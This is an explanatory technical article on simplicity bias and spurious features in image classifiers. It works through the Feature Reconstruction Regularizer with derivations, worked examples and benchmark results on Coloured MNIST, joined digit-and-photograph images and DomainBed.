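# Regularisers that make neural networks use all predictive features, and their effect outside the training distribution

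## How a network comes to rely on one feature

Suppose a neural network learns to tell swans from bears using photographs in which all the swans are white and all the bears are black. Either colour or shape is enough to predict the label, so a network that learned only one of them would do perfectly well on more photographs of this kind. But a network that learned only colour would label a black swan a bear, while one that learned only shape would label it a swan. If a network uses both, its answer depends on how much weight it gives each.

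Ordinary training tends to produce the colour network. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same example, with the white polar bear as the exception, and shows how far this tendency can go. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed several regularisers to counter it. A regulariser is a penalty added to the quantity that training minimises, so that training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. These regularisers push a network to use every feature that predicts the label, so that it can still use the others when one stops predicting it.

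### Basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as colour or shape, or a unit inside the network that responds to such a property. An image classifier consists of a backbone and a head. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns the image into a list of numbers called the hidden features. The head is the final linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden features to give a score for each class. This raw score, before conversion into a probability, is called a logit. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

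Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ and a logit $f(x)$, the average cross-entropy over $n$ examples is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right).$$

An example with a large logit adds almost nothing to this sum if the sign is right, and roughly the logit's absolute value if the sign is wrong. "Ordinary training" means minimising the average training loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Most practitioners also use weight decay, a penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights $w$ with strength $\tau$.

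In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the training data in some way. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in the test conditions that matter. A training set of white swans and black bears can't show whether colour is spurious, because that depends on the data the network is later used on.

A model can rely on a spurious feature and still have high average accuracy, because few examples break the correlation between that feature and the label. Researchers therefore split test data into groups by label and spurious feature (white swans, black swans, white bears, black bears) and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

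### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive features. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four.

In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues trained four standard architectures on 50,000 images, each with a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half alone is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A GoogLeNet given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, and all four architectures reached 100% on the joined images. Shah and colleagues then replaced one half of each test image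 with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which breaks the link between that half and the label. Replacing the photographs left the logits essentially unchanged, but replacing the digits shuffled the logits between the classes, so the networks had used only the digits.

The same pattern appeared on synthetic data, where a network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones used only the simple one. Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while every complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy feature and reached 94 to 95% on test data, so the bias reduced accuracy even in-distribution. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, nor did combining several networks or adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to cause errors.

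These datasets are extreme by design, since in most of them the simple feature always predicts the label during training. Simplicity bias is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) found that a stronger simplicity bias was associated with better out-of-distribution accuracy among fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a large network pretrained on images with captions.

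### The test beds

Four benchmarks recur in the work on regularisers.

- Coloured MNIST shows handwritten digits with a colour that goes with the label in training. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, put 1s on shades of red and 5s on shades of green, then tested on random colours.
- Waterbirds combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Bird and background match in about 95% of the training images; the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56 images.
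- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the hair is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, because blond men make up 1% of the data.
- DomainBed is a collection of image datasets that each span several domains, for instance photographs and drawings. A network trains on some domains and faces a different one in the test, and nobody specifies a spurious feature in advance.

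### Never learned, or learned and unused

The digit experiment does not show why shape, the harder feature, had too little effect on the network's predictions. The backbone may never have learned shape, in which case a regulariser has to change the backbone. Or the backbone may have learned it but the head gave it too little weight, in which case a penalty on the head alone could bring it into use.

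The usual way to test whether the backbone has learned the harder feature is last-layer retraining. Researchers train the whole network by ERM, freeze the backbone, and replace the head with a new one fitted on a small held-out set. All groups in this set are the same size, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the new head does well on the worst group, the backbone must already have learned the harder feature.

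Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of networks that relied on a spurious feature, and found that the earlier layers had often learned the neglected features too. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, as expected when the last layer stops using a feature that works for the common groups. In a second check, without retraining, a network whose training images contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% once plain grey replaced the backgrounds. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned some of what they used to recognise birds before training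 on the biased data.

The joined digit-and-photograph images are a harder case because the network learned from scratch. In training, the photograph always predicted the label, and Kirichenko and colleagues varied how reliably the digit did. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent. A network trained and tested on images without digits reached 90.

| Digit matches label in training | Ordinary test images | Digit blacked out | After retraining the head |
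|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| 99% | 0 | 62 | 81 |
| 95% | 82 | 85 | 90 |

In the top row, the backbone has lost most of the information it needed, since 62% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. In the middle row, with one exception in a hundred, the original network got every image in its worst group wrong, but a new head on the same backbone classified 81% of them correctly. The exceptions therefore moved much of the failure from the backbone to the head.

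LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network in which the true label depends on whether two inputs agree, while a third input on its own predicts the label most of the time. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut classifies most examples by a wide margin, little training signal remains for the harder feature, which is called gradient starvation. If exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to zero on the exceptions and to 100% on all other examples, even with enough data to learn the harder feature on its own. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns the harder feature too, without forgetting the shortcut. Longer training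 does not reliably fix the problem, however, since Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, showed for similar data that simplicity bias grows stronger in the late stages of training.

For large pretrained models, recent evidence indicates that most of the failure comes from the head, at least on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compared heads on the backbones of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. With CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for an ordinary head and 91.3% after last-layer retraining. With SigLIP 2, it was 67.4% and 92.2%. When the training data contained no mismatched birds, the ordinary heads fell to 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2.

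Their other task, identifying the gender of people placed in stereotyped surroundings, supported the head-only account less strongly. Retraining the head raised CLIP's score from 23.4% to 66.8%, but training the backbone to disregard backgrounds raised it to 75.7%. A backbone already trained on an enormous range of images is also an easy test of whether features are present, so the result is weak evidence about a network that learns everything from one biased dataset.

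Sometimes a network represents the harder feature, but in a form that is difficult to separate from the easier one. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used images of digits joined to photographs and measured how much of a network's response came from the photograph. The share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the head, compared with 95.6% for a network whose training data had no link between digit and label. Individual hidden features responded to both halves of the image, so reweighting those features could not keep one half and drop the other. Chew and Wang attributed this mixing to the step that averages over all positions in the image. Replacing that step with a trainable one raised the share to 95.2%.

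Spurious information can also enter a network's representations well before the head. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, changing the background noise lowered accuracy even when the classifier used the first layer's output. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retraining the head could improve performance on the worst group but leave the head susceptible to spurious features.

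The successes of last-layer retraining all depended on balanced data that somebody had to supply. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the held-out set and found that retraining brought significant gains only when that set was better balanced than the training set. Fitting a new head does little without balanced examples, which carry the information that the background is unreliable. A regulariser that works without such examples has to get a similar effect from a general preference among solutions.

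### The maximum-margin classifier

Why would a head give one useful feature most of the weight? The usual explanation starts from the maximum-margin classifier. Many different linear heads can separate two classes without error. The margin of such a head is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, and the maximum-margin classifier is the head for which this distance is largest. Put another way, it has the smallest weights that still give every training example a logit of at least 1 in the right direction:

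$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

When the classes are separable, ordinary training by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss is known to turn a linear head towards the maximum-margin direction.

This example uses two hidden features. Colour is +3 for white and −3 for black, and shape is +1 for a swan and −1 for a bear. A white swan is (3, 1) and a black bear is (−3, −1). All four heads below classify both correctly, with logits of exactly +1 and −1.

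| Head | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Margin | Logit for a black swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.0 (swan) |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 | −0.5 (bear) |
| Colour only | 0.33 | 0 | 3.00 | −1.0 (bear) |
| Maximum margin | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.16 | −0.8 (bear) |

The maximum-margin head uses both features, but colour supplies nine tenths of the logit, so the head classifies the black swan as a bear. If the two features had been on the same scale, the weights would have been 0.5 each and the black swan's logit would have been zero.

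Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, put this in general form. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the hidden features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ measures how strongly that direction drives the logit, then the squared size of the weights is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A network can use a high-variance direction with small weights. In the example, colour has nine times the variance of shape, so it can make the same contribution to the logit with a ninth of the squared weight. Weight decay, the most common regulariser, penalises squared weights, so it favours the dominant feature at any strength. When Holstege and colleagues rescaled the hidden features to equal variance in every direction before fitting the head, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 points with the backbone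 unchanged. But a spurious feature does not always have the largest variance, and the rescaling made no significant difference on a language benchmark where the spurious feature was the presence of negation words.

Training moves a head towards the maximum-margin classifier, but real heads may never reach it. Hill and colleagues found that retrained heads were still some way from it after ten times the usual number of training steps, and that a group's margin was a poor guide to its accuracy. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore a better description of the direction in which training moves a head than of the finished head. A feature's weight depends partly on its scale, but it also grows when many hidden units carry near-copies of the feature, which Addepalli and colleagues call feature replication.

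## Reconstructing features from the outputs: the method and its derivation

Addepalli and colleagues proposed the feature replication hypothesis to explain how a network can learn shape and still predict mostly from colour. Under this hypothesis, training fills the last hidden layer with near-copies of the simplest feature and leaves only a few units for harder ones. The head then moves towards the maximum-margin classifier on these hidden features, and a heavily copied feature gains most of the influence on the logit. Their remedy, the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR), penalises the error a second, small network makes when it rebuilds the hidden features from the logits. They released the paper, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023.

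### Copies in the hidden layer

The direct evidence comes from Coloured MNIST, on which Addepalli and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 32 hidden features. They classed a feature as colour or shape if its correlation with that property exceeded 90%, and found 26 colour features and 4 shape features. Yet shape was the better predictor, since it always matched the label in training, while the red and green colour ranges overlapped slightly. On test images, the colour features had an average correlation of 0.81 with the network's output, compared with 0.61 for the shape features. These results come from one small network on one dataset. The paper also mentions a 512-unit layer with 462 colour units, but only as an illustration.

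Later work partly supports the hypothesis. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features through separate outputs, so that every feature mattered equally. One network computed an easy feature (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs were on). It reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

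The tendency to favour the simplest feature, however, varies with the architecture and the task. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to identify colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they still learned colour most easily. On images with three objects and two-way labels, the ResNets instead favoured colour and texture over shape.

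Copying is also not harmful in itself. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, deleted random units from the last hidden layer of trained networks. In a 512-unit layer trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen units were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly and to reconstruct the whole layer almost exactly. The layer therefore held roughly five copies of its entire set of features, and averaging over them reduced noise and improved test accuracy. The copies appeared only when training used weight decay and reached zero training error. Copying the entire set leaves the proportions between features unchanged, whereas the feature replication hypothesis requires some features to be copied more than others.

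### A feature copied five times

Addepalli and colleagues worked out the effect of uneven copying in a small example. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features each equal the label plus their own noise:

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The two features are equally good, and either one classifies every example correctly. Now let the hidden layer contain five copies of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$.

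The hardest example with label +1 is the one where both features equal 0.5. All six hidden features are then 0.5, so the logit is half the sum of the six weights. The maximum-margin classifier needs a logit of at least 1 here, so the weights must add up to at least 2. The smallest sum of squares that achieves this puts 1/3 on each hidden feature. Five of those weights multiply the same feature, so the head actually computes

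$$\tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2.$$

A head could instead give both features an effective weight of 1, with 1/5 on each copy and 1 on $x_2$. Its squared weights would sum to 1.2, compared with 0.67 for the maximum-margin head.

Both heads give every training example a logit of at least 1 in the right direction, so both score 100% in-distribution. Suppose that $x_1$ then stops predicting the label and becomes pure noise centred on zero, so that $x_1 = n_1$. For an example with label +1, the maximum-margin head is right when

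$$5n_1 + 1 + n_2 > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n_1 > -\frac{1+n_2}{5}.$$

Since $n_1$ is uniform on an interval of length 1, the probability of this is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1+n_2}{5}$. The average of $n_2$ is zero, so the accuracy is 70%. For the equal-weight head, the logit is $n_1 + 1 + n_2$, which never falls below zero, so its accuracy stays at 100%. The maximum-margin head gets worse with more copies. Its accuracy with $d \ge 3$ copies is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1d$, which is 55% for 20 copies.

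| Head | Weight on copied feature | Weight on other feature | In-distribution | Copied feature becomes noise | Copied feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature only | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Maximum margin | 5/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column corresponds to the black swan, whose colour indicates the wrong label. The two features cancel, so the equal-weight head performs at chance. Equal weights therefore protect fully against a feature that becomes uninformative, but only partly against one that becomes misleading.

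Copying a feature has the same effect as increasing its scale, as with the swans and bears. To a linear head, five copies are equivalent to one that is $\sqrt5$ times as large, because both allow the same contribution to the logit with a fifth of the squared weight that a single copy at the original scale would need. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved a related result about scale. In their data, one feature always gives the right label, a shortcut on a larger scale is right 90% of the time, and the remaining inputs are noise. If the shortcut is large enough, its exceptions rare enough and the noise inputs numerous enough, the maximum-margin head depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, and classifies the exceptions by memorising their noise. With 300 inputs and 1,000 examples, a trained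 linear model got every training example right but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction. Slow convergence is little help in the copied-feature example, because the first gradient step from zero changes all six weights by the same amount, which already makes the effective weights 5 to 1.

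Uneven weights can also arise without copies or the maximum-margin effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with squared error on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors and the noise has variance 1, their formula gives a weight of 0.31 to a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.05 to one with 5%. Without noise, both weights would be 1. They showed that the shortcut can still dominate when training also limits the margin. A regulariser designed to counter copying and the maximum-margin tendency may therefore leave other causes of over-reliance on a simple feature in place.

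### The penalty

Let $f(x)$ be the list of $m$ hidden features and $W$ the head's weights, so that the logits are the $k$ numbers $W^\top f(x)$. FRR adds a decoder $T$, which takes the logits and produces an estimate of the hidden features. The penalty is the size of the error:

$$L_{\text{FRR}} = \lVert f(x) - T(W^\top f(x)) \rVert_p .$$

The standard decoder is linear and multiplies the logits by an $m \times k$ matrix $\phi$. Training keeps the backbone frozen and fits the head and decoder together by minimising the cross-entropy plus $\lambda L_{\text{FRR}}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Addepalli and colleagues call this step FRR-L. Only the penalty uses the decoder, so the finished classifier does not need it.

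The penalty works because the output layer is narrow. The Coloured MNIST network had 32 hidden features and a single logit. If that logit depends on colour alone, a linear decoder can rebuild all 26 colour features quite well, but it cannot rebuild the part of shape that is not predictable from colour. The output layer can only reduce this error by putting more weight on shape. Encoding all 26 colour features takes no more of the logit's capacity than encoding one, since a decoder that can rebuild one can rebuild the others too.

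This depends on the decoder being simple. Addepalli and colleagues also tried a two-layer decoder and a decoder that reused the head's own weights, and both did worse on DomainBed. They suggested that a deeper decoder may rebuild a complex feature even when the logits contain little information about it, so training does little to make the head use that feature more. Reusing the head's weights instead constrains the head too tightly, which lowers accuracy.

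A more direct alternative to FRR penalises the difference between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix. Reducing this difference to zero would make the head invertible for every possible hidden feature vector, but that is impossible with 10 logits and 1,024 hidden features. When tested, the penalty brought almost no improvement. FRR only penalises reconstruction errors on the training examples, where many hidden features vary together, so a few logits can carry much of the information.

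### Why the weights come out equal

For the copied-feature example, Addepalli and colleagues stated that the head with the lowest penalty, among those that classify every example correctly, gives the two features equal effective weights. Write the logit as $z = a x_1 + b x_2$, where $a$ is the sum of the five weights on the copies. The best linear decoder for feature $x_i$ multiplies $z$ by $E[z x_i]/E[z^2]$, which leaves an expected squared error of

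$$E[x_i^2] - \frac{E[z x_i]^2}{E[z^2]}.$$

Each noise term has variance 1/12, so $E[x_1^2] = E[x_2^2] = 13/12$. Both features contain the label, so $E[x_1 x_2] = 1$. Putting these in gives

$$\text{error}_1 = \frac{25}{144}\cdot\frac{b^2}{D}, \qquad \text{error}_2 = \frac{25}{144}\cdot\frac{a^2}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{13}{12}(a^2+b^2) + 2ab.$$

Each feature's error grows with the weight on the other feature, so the larger of the two errors is proportional to $\max(a,b)^2/D$. If $a$ is greater than $b$, raising $b$ to equal $a$ leaves the maximum unchanged and increases $D$, so the larger error falls. The same argument applies when $b$ is greater than $a$, so the larger error is smallest when $a = b$.

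When the copied feature has five times the weight of the uncopied one, as in the maximum-margin head, the error is 0.005 for the copied feature and 0.114 for the uncopied one. With equal weights, both errors are 1/24, or about 0.042. If the head used only the copied feature, the error for the uncopied one would be 0.160.

The published proof contains a mistake that does not affect its conclusion. It gives $E[z x_1]$ as $\tfrac{13}{12}a$ instead of $\tfrac{13}{12}a + b$, omitting the $b$ term that comes from $E[x_1 x_2] = 1$. The resulting formula gives an error of 0.82 at equal weights, about twenty times too high. Its minimum is still at equal weights because the two features are symmetric in the problem.

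The proposition concerns the average over examples of the largest error, but the proof minimises the largest of the average errors. This substitution doesn't change the result either. With equal weights, the two features have errors of the same size on every example, so both quantities equal 1/24. With any other weights, the largest average error is above 1/24, and the average of the largest error is at least as big. Addepalli and colleagues tried both quantities, with absolute errors, in their DomainBed experiments.

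The choice of norm matters much more. The result holds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which counts only the worst-reconstructed hidden feature, so five copies count no more than one. The $\ell_1$ norm reverses the preference here because it sums the absolute errors of all the hidden features. Its expected value is 1 for the equal-weight head and at most 1/3 for a head that uses only the copied feature, since that head reconstructs five of the six hidden features perfectly. Summing squared errors also favours the copied feature. With a linear decoder, this amounts to principal component analysis, and the best effective weights are about 5.3 to 1, slightly more lopsided than the maximum-margin weights. In the DomainBed experiments, the norm was tuned with $\ell_1$ among the options, so the proof does not cover every version of FRR that the paper tested.

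The proof also assumes that training minimises only the penalty once every example is classified correctly. Actual training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. A weak penalty moves the head only part of the way to equal weights, so the benefit depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Addepalli and colleagues simulated the example with 500 points per class and found that FRR gave the two features equal importance, but they chose the settings using data that resembled the shifted test set.

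### Variation within the classes

The factor 25/144 in the errors comes entirely from the noise. If the two noise terms have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the factor is $v_1 + v_2 + v_1 v_2$. Halving the width of the noise in the example reduces it to about a quarter of its value. Without noise, the factor is zero, and every head that uses at least one of the features reconstructs both perfectly.

This happens with the white swans and black bears if every swan has the same colour and shape values, and likewise for the bears. The decoder can then reconstruct the shape from the colour, so the penalty does not push the head to use shape. Netrapalli, one of FRR's inventors, lists as a caveat in the talk *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts* that the method needs some variation between the core and spurious features once the label is fixed. Real photographs usually have some, since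 swans differ in outline in ways that their colour does not predict. But the penalty responds to this variation, which need not be what makes shape useful for telling swans from bears.

### Equal weights and reliable features

The proof gives equal weights even if one feature is more reliable than the other. With noise variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, $D$ becomes $(1+v_1)a^2 + (1+v_2)b^2 + 2ab$. The argument about raising the smaller weight still works, so the minimum is at $a = b$ for any $v_1$ and $v_2$.

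Suppose the noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation 0.5 for shape and 1 for colour, so that the classes now overlap slightly. The most accurate linear classifier would instead weight each feature by the inverse of its noise variance. This gives shape four times the weight of colour and an accuracy of 98.7%. Shape alone gives 97.7% and equal weights give 96.3%, so adding colour with equal weight is worse than leaving it out. In training, the cross-entropy would pull the head back towards shape, and the outcome would again depend on $\lambda$.

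The case for equal weights is that we can't tell from the training data which feature will fail later. In the copied-feature example, only equal weights keep accuracy at 100% whichever of the two features turns into noise. The maximum-margin head does so only if the uncopied feature fails. Someone who knew that colour was spurious would do better to remove it, which last-layer retraining on balanced data in effect does. Without that knowledge, equal weights reduce the risk of relying on the feature that fails, but they lose some accuracy whenever one feature is better.

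Equal weights also don't give hidden features equal influence when the features have different scales. In the swan example, colour took the values ±3 and shape ±1, and a head with equal weights still classified the black swan as a bear. If we added noise within the classes to give the penalty something to act on, FRR would reduce the ratio of the weights from 3:1 to 1:1, but colour would still contribute three times as much as shape to the logit, so the error would remain. In this form, FRR corrects for the number of copies of a feature but not for the scale of each copy.

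The penalty also does not distinguish useful features from useless ones. If $x_2$ were noise unrelated to the label, the larger of the two average squared errors would still be smallest when $a$ and $b$ were equal in size, because the decoder has to rebuild the noise too. Addepalli and colleagues rely on ordinary training to fill the backbone with features relevant to the task, and they left open whether the method is robust to severely irrelevant features. A backbone pretrained on a broad set of images is likely to contain many features unrelated to birds or hair colour.

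### Training the backbone

The full method has three stages. The first trains the whole network with ERM. The second, FRR-L, freezes the backbone and retrains the head. The third, FRR-FLFT (fixed linear fine-tuning), freezes the head and decoder from FRR-L and fine-tunes the backbone. Its loss is again the cross-entropy plus FRR, with a separate penalty strength.

Addepalli and colleagues drew on earlier work for the order of the stages. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of adapting a pretrained network. Training the head first and then the whole network gave an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 66.2% for training only the head and 59.3% for training everything at once. FRR-FLFT also trains the head first, but then keeps it frozen.

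Addepalli and colleagues froze the head because the penalty is easy to reduce when the whole network can change. FRR-L has to rebuild a fixed set of hidden features, so the head must carry more information. If the backbone can change too, it can instead produce hidden features that are easier to rebuild. In the extreme case, all of its units become copies of one simple feature that predicts the training labels. A single logit then rebuilds the whole layer perfectly, so the penalty is zero even though the simplicity bias is worse than before.

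The network can also get around the penalty by rescaling its hidden features. If the hidden features become ten times smaller and the head's weights ten times larger, the logits stay the same, but the reconstruction error falls by a factor of ten. Freezing the head discourages this, because shrinking the hidden features then shrinks the logits too and raises the cross-entropy.

With both the head and a linear decoder fixed, the penalty in the third stage is zero only when $f(x) = \phi W^\top f(x)$. The hidden features then span at most as many dimensions as there are logits, so the third stage narrows the hidden layer towards whatever the head already uses. This can refine both colour and shape if the head uses both, which Addepalli and colleagues describe as sharpening the features, but the penalty does not preserve shape if the head ignores it. Their proof covers only the head, so only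 experiments support the third stage.

All of this assumes that ERM has already put the harder feature into the backbone, and Netrapalli lists reasonably diverse hidden features as FRR's other requirement. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones, so they may be missing from the backbone. Tsoy and Konstantinov described a more severe failure. When the simple features are enough to classify the whole training set, the network can lose even the traces of other features that its random starting weights provided, which leaves FRR-L little to recover.

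The prospects are better when the shortcut has exceptions. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a harder core feature, and found that separate groups of units learned the two. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature matched it in 99% of examples, but they also kept the spurious feature. Retraining the head on balanced data worked mainly by lowering the weights on the spurious feature's units. FRR has no balanced data to identify those units, so it can help only to the extent that the spurious feature has more copies than the core feature.

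## What feature reconstruction achieved, from coloured digits to DomainBed

Addepalli and colleagues tested FRR on coloured digits, on digits joined to photographs, and on DomainBed. Its accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training (ERM) by about 6, 16 and 3 percentage points respectively. In the first two experiments they could also measure how much the network used the harder feature. They could measure only accuracy on DomainBed, because it has no designated spurious feature. The gain on DomainBed also depends heavily on the dataset and on which ERM result is used as the baseline.

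### Coloured digits

On Coloured MNIST, Addepalli and colleagues applied FRR-L to the network with 26 colour features and 4 shape features. Accuracy on digits with random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.6%. The average correlation with the output fell from 0.81 to 0.71 for colour features and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for shape features. The backbone stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from the new weights in the head.

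Colour still had more influence than shape, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a random colour points to the wrong digit in half of the test images. A network that used only colour would score 50%, and one that used only shape would score close to 100%. If colour and shape had equal influence, the network would get half of the misleading images right and all of the others, for a total of 75%. FRR aims at equal influence, so its 64.9% is a partial success even by its own standard. The experiment is also small, and the published result has no measure of spread over repeated runs.

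### Digits joined to photographs

In the second experiment, Addepalli and colleagues extended Shah and colleagues' dataset of joined images from two classes to ten. Each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and each digit is always paired with the same class of photograph, so either half identifies the class. A separate ResNet-18 backbone extracts 512 features from each half, and a single head receives all 1,024. To measure how well the network could classify from photographs alone, Addepalli and colleagues replaced the 512 digit features of every test image with the average of those features over the MNIST images. A network that had ignored the photographs would then score about 10%.

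The ERM network scored 51.9% on this test, so it made some use of the photographs. It scored 97.4% when Addepalli and colleagues averaged the photograph features instead. They also fitted a new head to the same backbone on images with shuffled digits, where only the photographs were informative. This head scored 65.1%, so the original network used the photographs less than its hidden features allowed. FRR-L, which had no such data, scored 59.1%, a little over half the way from 51.9% to 65.1%.

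No head on the ERM backbone could recover most of the missing accuracy. A whole network trained from scratch on images with shuffled digits reached 88.5%, so the ERM backbone had learned much less about the photographs than it could have. FRR's last stage, which fine-tunes the backbone with the head and decoder frozen, raised photograph-only accuracy to 68.1%. A new head fitted to this backbone with shuffled digits reached 77.4%, compared with 65.1% for the ERM backbone, so the backbone had improved. The digits remained just as useful, with 99.5% accuracy from digits alone and 99.8% on ordinary test images.

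The derivation of FRR doesn't explain why the backbone should improve. A plausible explanation is that the penalty restores the training signal that the photograph backbone lost to gradient starvation. The decoder predicts the photograph features from the logits, which already identify the class, so the reconstruction error gives the photograph backbone a target for each class. The backbone can get closer to that target only by recognising the class from the photograph.

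If this explanation is right, the result depends on the two separate backbones. In an ordinary network, where every hidden unit can respond to the whole image, a unit could reach its target by copying the digit. The last stage might then add to the feature replication that FRR is meant to counter. Separate backbones also reserve half of the hidden layer for the photograph, so the digit can't take over those units. They also prevent single units from mixing the two halves of the image, a problem that limited last-layer retraining in Chew and Wang's experiments. The architecture makes the measurements clean, but it also makes the problem easier than in most real networks.

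The test is also fairly mild, because averaging the digit features only makes the digits uninformative. In Shah and colleagues' test the digits could be misleading, which is harder for a head with equal weights. The published results for FRR do not include a test with misleading digits.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Addepalli and colleagues ran enough variants to separate the penalty's effect from that of extra training. Retraining the head with plain cross-entropy gave 52.7% from photographs alone, less than a point above the original network. Hill and colleagues likewise found that retraining does little when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Penalising the difference between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix, a more direct way to make the head invertible, gave 52.9%.

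They then fine-tuned the network for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data) in eight ways. The figures are percentage accuracies from photographs alone.

| Head before fine-tuning | Layers fine-tuned | Cross-entropy only | Cross-entropy plus FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | All | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Plain retraining | Backbone only | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| FRR-L | All | 61.8 | 62.1 |
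| FRR-L | Backbone only | 63.7 | 68.1 |

The penalty added less than a point when every layer could change, but between 4 and 6 points when the head was frozen. This supports the concern that a network can reduce the reconstruction error without using more features, and suggests that freezing the head makes this harder. Starting from the FRR-L head rather than the plain one added 8 to 10 points in every comparison, so the gains from the two stages were largely separate. With the FRR-L head in place, fine-tuning the backbone with cross-entropy alone accounted for about half of the last stage's improvement.

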